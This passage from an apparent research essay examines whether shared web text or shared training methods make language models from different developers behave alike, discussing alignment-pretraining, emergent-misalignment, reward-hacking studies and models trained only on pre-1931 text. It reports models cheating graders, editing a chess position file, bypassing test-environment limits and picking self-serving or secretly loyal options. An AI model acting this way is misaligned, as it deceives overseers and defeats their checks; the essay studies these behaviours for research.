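independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Two coins land the same way half the time, so agreement among that few models would be unremarkable. Testing more models hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand assistants are worth less than two independent ones.

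The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and at 0.1 the ten models would count as 5.3 independent models. The relevant correlation is hard to measure because it depends on how the models would have changed together if developers had made different choices. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for a sign test. Still, the p-value of 0.002 is little evidence about models that might be trained in another way.

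It is better evidence about the ten models themselves, though less so where the increase is small. Sakib and colleagues report confidence intervals for five models. All five intervals exclude zero, but they extend about 13 points in either direction. An interval that wide around Mistral Small's 6.9-point increase would include zero.

The study also didn't test base models, so its results can't show that alignment training caused the effect. If base models reacted to the elimination rule in the same way, pretraining would be the likelier source. The people and fictional machines described in text often act ruthlessly when their survival is at stake, and a good predictor of text would learn that pattern.

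The models also differed in how often they chose harmful memes without any pressure. Google's Gemma 3 12B did so 79% of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 26%. Under pressure, most models mentioned harm or risk less often when they chose a harmful meme. For GPT-5.1, the share of harmful choices with such a mention fell from 100% to 43%, but for Gemma 3 27B it rose from 29% to 39%.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested a broader sample of 24 models from nine developers. They used 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and protection of private data, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variance. They compare this factor to general intelligence in people, but concede that it could reflect developers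 applying similar training to many behaviors at once. A company that invests in safety probably works on honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together, so its models would improve on all three even if the behaviors shared no mechanism inside the network.

Such a factor can exist only if models differ, and these models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66. Their scores for handling harmful content were uniformly high, averaging 4.65, while those for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to 5.00. This may be because every major developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests, but not all give privacy the same attention. Many models shared a weakness to adversarial attacks, and 14 of them, including the top three, had their lowest scores in that category.

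### Changing what a model reads about AI

Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, but changing the pretraining text can. In January 2026, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reported training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. All had the same design and the same prediction task, but their training text treated AI differently:

- One version read ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
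- For another, a blocklist removed discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, which took out about 9% of the text.
- A third read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave. These made up about 1% of the total.
- The last read the ordinary text plus a similar amount of synthetic material in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

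The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with an acceptable option and a misaligned one. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developer's specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers used them to check whether the effect would carry over. Finally, all four models went through the same SFT and DPO, closely following the Olmo 3 recipe.

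The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The post-trained models received no description of themselves as AI assistants.

| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
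| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Every base model had learned to predict text, yet the rates on the matched questions ranged from 9% to 51%. The prediction task therefore doesn't determine how a model expects an AI to behave. The content of the text matters a great deal, which is evidence that the shared corpus may cause common misbehavior. Models trained on the modern web all learn from many of the same stories and warnings about AI.

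Post-training reduced the range on the matched questions from 42 points to 22. The benefit of good examples mostly remained, while the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. The filtering benefit was nearly 10 points, though, when the prompt described the models as AI assistants.

After post-training, the model that had read the bad examples chose the misaligned option less often than the model that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. Timing seems to matter, because when they confined the bad examples to a final billion tokens of training, the base model's rate rose to 73.5% and was still 45.7% after post-training.

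I would trust the result for good examples more than the result for filtering.

Random guessing would select the misaligned option half the time, close to the unfiltered base model's 44.7%. This model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score exactly 50%. Some of the base model's apparent misalignment may therefore come from guessing or position bias. The fall to 9.2% is much harder to explain this way, although the documents closely resembled the test. Fiction about benevolent AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked far less well.

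Because of cost, the researchers trained each version only once, and they tested stated choices rather than actions. The finished Olmo 3 7B model chose the misaligned option on only 15.2% of the matched questions, compared with 34.9% for the unfiltered model. Most of its post-training data was also used for the unfiltered model, and it had no special supplement of good examples. So something else, perhaps its much longer pretraining or its reinforcement learning, can have as large an effect as those examples.

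### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Different training mistakes could also lead models to misbehave in the same way. In 2025, a team including Jan Betley and Owain Evans fine-tuned an assistant to write insecure code and found that it misbehaved far beyond programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model suggested that a bored user try expired medications and named Hitler as its favorite historical figure.

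Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that several harmful datasets seemed to produce misalignment in the same way. For each fine-tuned model, they compared its internal states during misaligned and aligned answers and took the average difference as a direction. Directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. They could also use these directions to increase or reduce misalignment.

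If this held generally, one developer's bad medical data and another's bad code could produce the same kind of broadly harmful model. But a high cosine between datasets isn't evidence that different developers' models share a direction, because separately trained networks can store the same information along different directions, as the monolingual models did. Comparing their directions requires first finding a map between the networks.

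In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that even one base model doesn't always have a common direction. They rewrote harmful training data in a different format but kept its content. For instance, they turned bad advice about blood donation into a programming task whose solution contained the same advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

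The directions changed too:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

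A value near zero means the directions are unrelated. Li and colleagues also tested removing directions from the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which before this gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found therefore appears to depend on the datasets having a similar format.

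Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They measured this resemblance inside each model before fine-tuning. The farther a prompt was from the data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That correlation overstates how predictable a single answer is, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result.

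They also reject the popular explanation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08 across the four models. But it was −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma, so in Olmo an evil persona produced much the same pattern as fine-tuning. A persona might also be stronger on prompts that resemble its training data, so both accounts could be right.

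Emergent misalignment occurred in models from Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute. The prediction task may be one reason, because a writer who gives malicious advice on one subject may well do so on another. However, these experiments started with finished assistants, so they can't show whether pretraining or post-training made the models susceptible. Tice and colleagues tried and failed to prevent the effect by adding good examples to the pretraining text.

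### Large differences in cheating

Models from different developers also tend to engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task's automated scoring instead of doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code. When asked, the models could explain that users didn't want this.

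The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. These are minimum estimates, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

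These rates are fairly close, but the models cheated in different ways. GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models more often bypassed the restrictions of their test environment, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI concluded that capability alone doesn't explain the cheating, and that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape it.

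The differences are much larger across a wider range of models. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

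The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Rates also varied widely on CheatBench, a separate test from the Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% to 78% for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

The prediction task and the shared corpus are poor explanations for differences this large, because all of these models were trained to predict human text and were probably trained on much of the same web data. The task and corpus could still explain why the tendency to cheat exists, with developers suppressing it to different degrees. But then the finished models' behavior would depend mainly on what developers do after pretraining. Cheating is therefore a much weaker example of convergence than "every model cheats" would suggest.

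### Reinforcement learning as a shared pressure

Models from separate developers may also cheat because they are trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards any output that passes a program's check, whether or not the model did the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan describing this as a common origin of reward hacking.

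In February 2025, TIME reported early evidence from an experiment in which Palisade Research had seven models play chess against Stockfish, a program they had almost no chance of beating. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, among the first language models to use large-scale reinforcement learning, sometimes tried to win by hacking. In one game, o1-preview edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this kind of hacking only when researchers prompted them. All four models were pretrained on human text, so that can't explain the difference, though o1-preview and R1 were also better at working through problems.

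Reinforcement learning might teach a model many separate tricks, each useful on one kind of task, or a general strategy of working out what the grader checks and satisfying it. Researchers call the general strategy reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes it as a pattern that favors whatever actions the model predicts will earn a high reward. This describes the model's behavior without assuming that anything inside the network resembles a human motive.

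*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

To illustrate the reason, suppose each training step that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds, relative to honest work, by 1.01. A local trick is rewarded in only one environment, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all of them. Training lasts 1,000 steps in either case.

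| Strategy | Starting odds | After 1,000 steps in one environment | After 10 steps in each of 100 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local trick | 1 to 100 | 210 to 1 | 1.1 to 100 |
| Reward-seeking | 1 to 10,000 | 2.1 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

In a single environment, the trick remains 100 times as likely as reward-seeking because both grow at the same rate. With 100 environments, each trick gets only 10 of the 1,000 steps and barely grows, while reward-seeking gets all of them and becomes more likely than honest work. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, similarly found that reward-seeking could dominate even when it started out less likely, if the training was varied enough.

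This would be a pressure toward similar models that is unrelated to predicting text. Two developers that shared no training data or teacher model could both end up with reward-seeking models, simply because both trained on many automatically graded tasks. Reinforcement learning is a shared training method, so it belongs to the practice explanation, and developers could change it. But it also resembles the task explanation, because the likeness would come from the demands of the graded tasks rather than from copying. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that the strategy isn't inevitable and probably arises when the reward depends only on the result. On that view, graders that also rewarded staying on task would weaken the pressure.

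Direct tests of the prediction have had mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably went through less reinforcement learning than o3, and on less varied tasks, so both results could be consistent with the theory. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

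Reward hacking also seems to spread less widely than the misbehavior caused by insecure code. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed environments that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, it cheated on many other graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot. It did do harmful things of this kind when the prompt said that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Reinforcement learning could therefore make several developers' models cheat in similar ways without making them behave alike in other respects.

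OpenAI and Anthropic train their models heavily with reinforcement learning, yet those models have the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker, so the pressure to cheat can be overcome. Better graders or later alignment training may have counteracted it.

Pretraining may matter here too, because reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that already occurs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's starting tendencies affect what it learns. In the invented example, if reward-seeking had started at odds of 1 to 1,000,000, the same training would have raised it to about 2%. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI systems might lower the starting odds. But Tice and colleagues stopped at DPO, so it is unknown whether the benefit of such text would persist after large-scale reinforcement learning.

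## Models trained only on text from before 1931

Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI in their models' training data but kept the rest of the modern web. A few groups have excluded the modern web entirely by training "vintage" language models only on old books, newspapers and other historical documents.

These models offer a rare way to test whether a shared corpus makes models alike, because nearly every other language model has learned from the modern web, either directly or by distillation from a model that did. Monolingual models differ in the language of their corpus, but they still learn from modern text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ask how much of what researchers know about language models is about human language and culture in general, and how much is specific to the web.

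If a model trained only on pre-1931 text shares a habit with modern chatbots, the modern web can't be necessary for that habit. If it lacks the habit, the web becomes a likelier cause, though the model's smaller size or poorer data could also be responsible. Old and modern text also overlap, because many old books are online and people still use expressions from them. If old and modern models both compare time to a river, for example, they might have learned it from the same tradition.

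### talkie and its web-trained twin

Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model built by Levine and colleagues, is the largest vintage model they know of. They pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because older works are in the public domain in the United States.

For comparison, they trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. This model was also trained on 260 billion tokens, according to its model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*. Few comparisons isolate the training text this well. But there is only one model of each kind, so some differences between them could be due to chance, just as models trained from different random seeds differ.

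The two base models performed similarly on tests of language understanding and numeracy. The web model did better on tests of knowledge, but Levine and colleagues roughly halved the gap by removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect the rest comes from scanning errors in the old text and from differences in the subjects it covers.

The results for language and numeracy suggest that models can learn these skills from either corpus, as the task explanation predicts. But they are weak evidence that the models behave alike, because models can get similar scores while giving different answers. Two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly might both be right on as few as 20% of them. Levine and colleagues report average accuracy but not how often the twins make the same mistakes.

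Other skills depend heavily on the corpus. In a Python programming test, the researchers showed vintage and web-trained models a few sample programs and gave them 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse, although they improved slowly with more training. They solved only problems that needed one line of code or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

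### How talkie learned to chat

Ordinary instruction data would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant should sound. Levine and colleagues therefore built their own post-training process, which had three steps:

1. They made pairs of instructions and responses from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and used them for SFT.
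2. They generated prompts that asked for summaries, information or the next turn of a conversation. talkie answered these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and DPO trained talkie toward the ones Claude preferred. On prompts not used in training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, kept the better ones and used them for more SFT.

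After the second step, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters was "speaking in listicles", or writing its answers as lists. Levine and colleagues cite this as an example of AI feedback giving the model modern habits. This is small but suggestive evidence for the practice explanation, because a model pretrained without chatbot text developed a typical chatbot habit after a chatbot had judged its answers.

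But the old text may have contributed too. In the second step, Claude only chose between answers that talkie had written. In the idealized preference training that Shapira and colleagues analyzed, a response can become more common only if the model already gives it sometimes. In the first step, talkie had learned from cookbooks and etiquette manuals, which often contain lists, so Claude's choices may have amplified an existing tendency to write lists.

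Levine and colleagues don't report how often the model wrote lists before and after the second step. To test whether Claude's preferences caused the change, researchers could train copies of the same SFT checkpoint on the same prompts with different judges, including human readers and a judge that chose at random. If lists became common only with Claude as judge, Claude's preferences would be the likely cause. If they became common with every judge except the random one, the cause would more likely be a widely shared preference for lists.

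Giving the web-trained twin the same post-training would separately test whether the pretraining text affects how readily a model picks up the habit. An outside developer, Jiminator, has started something close to this. Jiminator released *talkie-web-13b-it-dpo (partial checkpoint)*, a version of the twin at step 1,500 of 4,000 in preference training with Claude as judge, but reported no results.

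### TypewriterLM and fine-tuning without modern answers

In a second project, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern language out of the fine-tuning data as well. *A Language Model from 1913* describes their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. They pretrained it on about 2.6 passes through 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library.

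For fine-tuning, the researchers took responses from historical passages and used a program to check that every word in a response appeared either in its source passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The program allowed small changes, such as a different ending on a word. For instance, a response based on a passage about beekeeping couldn't call a hive "efficient" unless the passage used that word.

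They fine-tuned the same base model in two ways. The LIMA version was trained on 1,030 examples for 15 passes, and Claude wrote most of the instructions. The Self-Instruct version was trained on 287,860 examples for one pass, with instructions written by a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM. Modern models still helped choose the examples for both versions, so a modern judge's preferences could have influenced the data even though its vocabulary didn't.

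Luo and colleagues compared both versions with GPT-1900, which was pretrained on text from before 1900 and fine-tuned on responses that modern models wrote freely. GPT-4o-mini chose the LIMA version's answer over GPT-1900's on 46.5% of prompts, and the Self-Instruct version's on 42.0%. Neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900 on instructions that a program could check. A model can therefore learn to follow instructions, at least at this modest level, without imitating modern answers.

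These results don't isolate the effect of modern instruction data, because TypewriterLM is more than twice the size of GPT-1900 and was pretrained on different text. GPT-4o-mini may also have favored answers that sounded modern. Luo and colleagues didn't fine-tune a third copy of TypewriterLM on modern responses, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

They measured how well each model predicted short descriptions of historical events, before and after post-training. The results are in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

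| Model | Post-training | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | Historical responses | 1.235 to 1.227 | 1.604 to 1.616 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | Historical responses | 1.235 to 1.958 | 1.604 to 2.540 |
| talkie | Historical responses, then Claude's judgments and chats | 1.138 to 1.320 | 1.605 to 1.870 |
| GPT-1900 | Modern responses | 1.455 to 1.541 | 2.038 to 2.186 |

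Post-training with modern models does not seem to have taught talkie and GPT-1900 much recent history. If it had, later events should have become less surprising relative to earlier ones, but the ratio between the two hardly changed, going from 1.41 to 1.42 for talkie and from 1.40 to 1.42 for GPT-1900. The ratio shifted by far the most in TypewriterLM's LIMA version, whose responses contained only historical vocabulary. Training on a tiny dataset 15 times over probably changed that model more than the age of the text did.

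In a test of recall, talkie gave the year and a further correct detail for 34.5% of events before 1931 after post-training, compared with 2.9% before post-training. For later events, the figure was 0.0% both before and after. This also suggests that modern feedback brought out knowledge talkie already had, without adding much about later history. The feedback may have influenced style much more, as the lists suggest, but this test didn't measure style.

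### The effect of old and modern wording

Luo and colleagues also tested whether models reason better about familiar prose. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that needed modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the rest in the style of the 1800s.

| Model | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|
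| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Both web-trained models scored lower, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 scored higher and talkie's score barely changed. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 15 points to less than 2. The first column covers a larger set of questions than the second, but scores moved in the same direction when Luo and colleagues compared the same questions in both styles. Models trained on the web therefore share a weakness that vintage models don't have, which is direct evidence that a shared corpus can make models alike. However, Claude wrote the "old" prose as an imitation, and real writing from the period might have given different results.

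### Later comparisons with modern models

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, independently tested talkie and its twin side by side. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some asked the model to restore a missing sentence, for example, or to answer as a particular kind of writer would have. For open-weight models, they checked whether the model gave an authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The table shows how often it did.

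| Base model | Missing text | Writing in a given voice | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2% | 14.9% | 34.4% |

On all three kinds of question, the twin scored closer to the original Qwen2.5 than to talkie, although it shares talkie's architecture and developers. The training text therefore seems to affect the probabilities a model assigns to different wordings more than its architecture or developers do, as the mathematics of prediction implies. Modern language models wrote some of the wrong answers, so models trained on the web may have been especially likely to choose them.

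Fine-tuning can partly undo the effect of the original training corpus. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on period text raised its score for filling in missing text almost to talkie's level, but helped much less with writing in a given voice.

Underwood and colleagues also had models write their own answers and trained a classifier to distinguish real historical prose from machine-written imitations. A score of 100 means the classifier rates a model's answers the same as real passages. The talkie base model scored 32.6 and its post-trained version 32.1, not far above GPT-5.6 at 28.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 24.0. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model fully escapes "a shared LLM style".

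This is the closest anyone has come to finding a modern chatbot habit in a vintage model. The talkie base model was trained only on text from before 1931 and had never received feedback from Claude, so neither the modern web nor post-training can explain its low score. But the classifier measures only how far a model's writing is from human writing, so two models can get the same score while writing differently from each other. The base model also restored the missing text correctly only 1.5% of the time when it had to write the answer itself, so some of its prose may have looked artificial because it was bad. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 scored 88.4, which shows that models trained to predict text don't have to write in a recognizably artificial style. The web-trained twin would have been a useful comparison, but it wasn't among the models that wrote answers.

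In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave talkie and GPT-5.5 the same unfinished sentences about moral questions. One was about a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can support the household. They then had 240 people each talk to one of the models and predict its answers. Participants' average rating of how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest fell by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale among those assigned to talkie, and by 0.15 points among those assigned to GPT-5.5.

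The two models evidently left people with different impressions of the past, but the study measured people's beliefs, not the models' dispositions. The researchers selected one answer per model for each sentence, and participants knew what kind of model they were using. Yakura and colleagues note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date. The twin, a base model, comes close, but talkie's developers haven't released a chat version.

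### What nobody has measured

No published study has compared talkie's representations with those of its twin or any other modern model. The Talkie J-Space project's *Talkie Web 13B Base J-Space* provides matrices that translate the twin's internal states at each layer into the terms of its last layer, but it reports no comparison with talkie. It is therefore not yet known whether a rotation can match talkie and its twin as well as it matched models trained in different languages.

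Nor has anyone published a test of whether vintage models share modern models' habits:

- Nobody has reported which metaphors talkie favors, so it is unknown whether it usually compares time to a river.
- Nobody has measured whether it defers to a professor's opinion or gives way when a user objects.
- Nobody has tested it for anchoring, framing or the other cognitive biases found in modern models.

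Several of these tests would need only the base model, which is public. Reward hacking would be harder to study, because models that can write only the simplest programs have little opportunity to exploit a grader.

### Leaks, scanning errors and modern judges

Keeping later text out of the corpus is difficult. The 7B version of talkie produced information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13B version produces some details of World War II and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the two TypewriterLM leaks to series of official publications that began before 1913. The library records gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the filter.

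Leaks of this kind are a serious problem for testing whether a model can predict the future. They matter less for testing the influence of the web, because the leaks that were traced came from printed government records, not web pages or chatbot conversations. But Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later attitudes would be harder to detect than later events.

Scanning errors complicate the comparison between the twins. Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The web-trained twin didn't have this problem, so a difference between the two could come from errors in the older text rather than its age. A similarity would be harder to dismiss, since the errors should make the models less alike.

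Vintage models are also small by current standards. talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 5% of what the largest Olmo 3 training run used, and it scored about the same on the original HellaSwag test as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. If models become alike only as they get better at prediction, talkie may be too weak to show it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would be enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT.

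Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from British and American English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) instead trained models with 47 million to 349 million parameters on Polish text from before 1918. When the prompt used the old spelling "-cya", the largest of these models switched to the modern "-cja" in 3% of cases, while two modern Polish models did so in 45% and 77%. But the larger of the two modern models predicted cleanly transcribed old text almost as well as the best historical model did, so most of what it had learned from modern Polish still applied.

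Modern models also judged many of these tests. Claude, which had already served as a judge in talkie's training, assessed the content of the free answers in *Chronologic*, and GPT-4o-mini compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900. If such judges give higher scores to answers that resemble a modern chatbot's, they can make a vintage model more like a modern chatbot during training and then score it higher for that resemblance in evaluation. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the probabilities that the base models assign to fixed answers, as Underwood and colleagues did in their other test.

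## How an experiment can separate the two explanations

talkie and its web-trained twin learned from different text, but nobody has put both of them through the same post-training. The models that Itzhak and colleagues cross-tuned did go through the same post-training, but their base models had all learned from the modern web. Each study changes some possible causes of likeness and leaves others alone. If a cause never changes, its effect stays invisible, however large it is.

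### Seven designs

| Design | What changes | What stays the same | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tracing | The training stage | The base model and its developer | Whether a stage created a habit or brought it out, and which part of the stage did so |
| Prompting base models | The text before the request | The trained network | How a finished assistant would behave by default |
| Injecting fine-tuning examples | A few examples | The base model, the other data and the method | Where the model's existing preferences came from |
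| Cross-tuning | The base model and the instruction data | The fine-tuning method | The effect of anything the base models share |
| Filtering or adding pretraining text | Text on one subject | The architecture, the other text and the post-training | The effect of the other text |
| Changing the corpus | All the pretraining text | The architecture and the amount of training | Which difference between the corpora matters, such as age, subject or scanning errors |
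| Calibrating against chance | Which inputs the researchers pair, or whether the networks are trained | The measure of similarity | Why the remaining similarity exists |

Stage tracing, prompting, injected examples and cross-tuning can all link a habit to pretraining, but they can't show whether it comes from the prediction task or from the web text. They either keep the same pretraining text or swap one web corpus for another.

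The effects of post-training are also hard to separate, because several components change at once. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compared Meta's assistant with two Tülu 3 checkpoints built on the same Llama 3.1 base. It defines a recipe as the combination of training method, data, curation and output format. Distillation from a reasoning model had the largest observed influence on how models conversed, but it changes the data and the format together, so their effects can't be separated. Yao and colleagues likewise couldn't determine which component makes a model give way to objections.

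The chance baseline depends on the measure, so researchers need to compute it for each measure they use. Usama and Chang found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports almost no similarity between untrained networks on its own measure.

### The additive model

The way to compare two causes directly is to cross them, which means training a model for every combination of corpus and recipe. The standard analysis then splits each model's behavior into five parts:

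behavior = overall mean + corpus effect + recipe effect + interaction + noise

The corpus effect is the difference between the average for one corpus and the overall average, and the recipe effect is the same difference for one recipe. The interaction is the part that depends on the particular combination of corpus and recipe. Noise is the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

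Here is an invented example. The numbers are the percentage of prompts on which a model shows some habit, and noise is zero.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 62 | 58 | 60 |
| Historical text | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Average | 46 | 42 | 44 |

The overall mean is 44. Web text averages 60 and historical text 28, so the corpus effect is ±16. The two recipes average 46 and 42, so the recipe effect is ±2. Adding these effects to the mean gives the value in every cell (44 + 16 + 2 = 62, for example), so there is no interaction.

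Suppose that a researcher has only the web models. Their mean is 60, and the only visible difference, ±2, comes from the recipe. The researcher would correctly conclude that the recipe explains all the variation between these two models, but would miss a cause eight times as large. The 16 points from the web text are still there, but they are now part of the mean, so testing a hundred more web models wouldn't reveal them.

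Most comparisons of language models have this problem. *Displacement Geometry*, for example, calls Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo "independently trained" because their designs and data pipelines differ, but their data overlaps. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining copies of one model on different corpora and then fine-tuning them identically, but rejected the idea as "costly and unrealistic".

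Adding historical text separates the effect of the web from the mean, but the mean still includes the effects of other shared causes. All four invented models learned English, and they share an architecture and a prediction task. A high mean is therefore consistent with the task explanation but does not prove it. Whether a mean of 44% is high also depends on the habit. On the opinion test for sycophancy, 50% is neutral, while for a metaphor the natural comparison is how often people use it.

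### When the recipe matters only for some corpora

The interaction can be the most interesting part. In this second invented example, the web models are unchanged:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 62 | 58 |
| Historical text | 50 | 6 |

The mean is still 44 and the corpus effect is still ±16, but the recipe effect is now ±12 and the interaction is ±10. The recipes look interchangeable on web text because pretraining has already produced the habit, but on historical text recipe A produces it almost by itself and recipe B doesn't.

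A study of web models would find a small recipe effect in both examples, although the recipes are nearly equivalent in one and very different in the other. In the second example, a developer who tried to remove the habit by replacing the web text but kept recipe A would still see most of it.

Some apparent interactions arise only because effects are measured in percentage points. A habit that already occurs 98% of the time can't rise by another 10 points, so a recipe may seem to have less effect in that case. Analyzing log-odds instead reduces this problem.

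### Noise and random seeds

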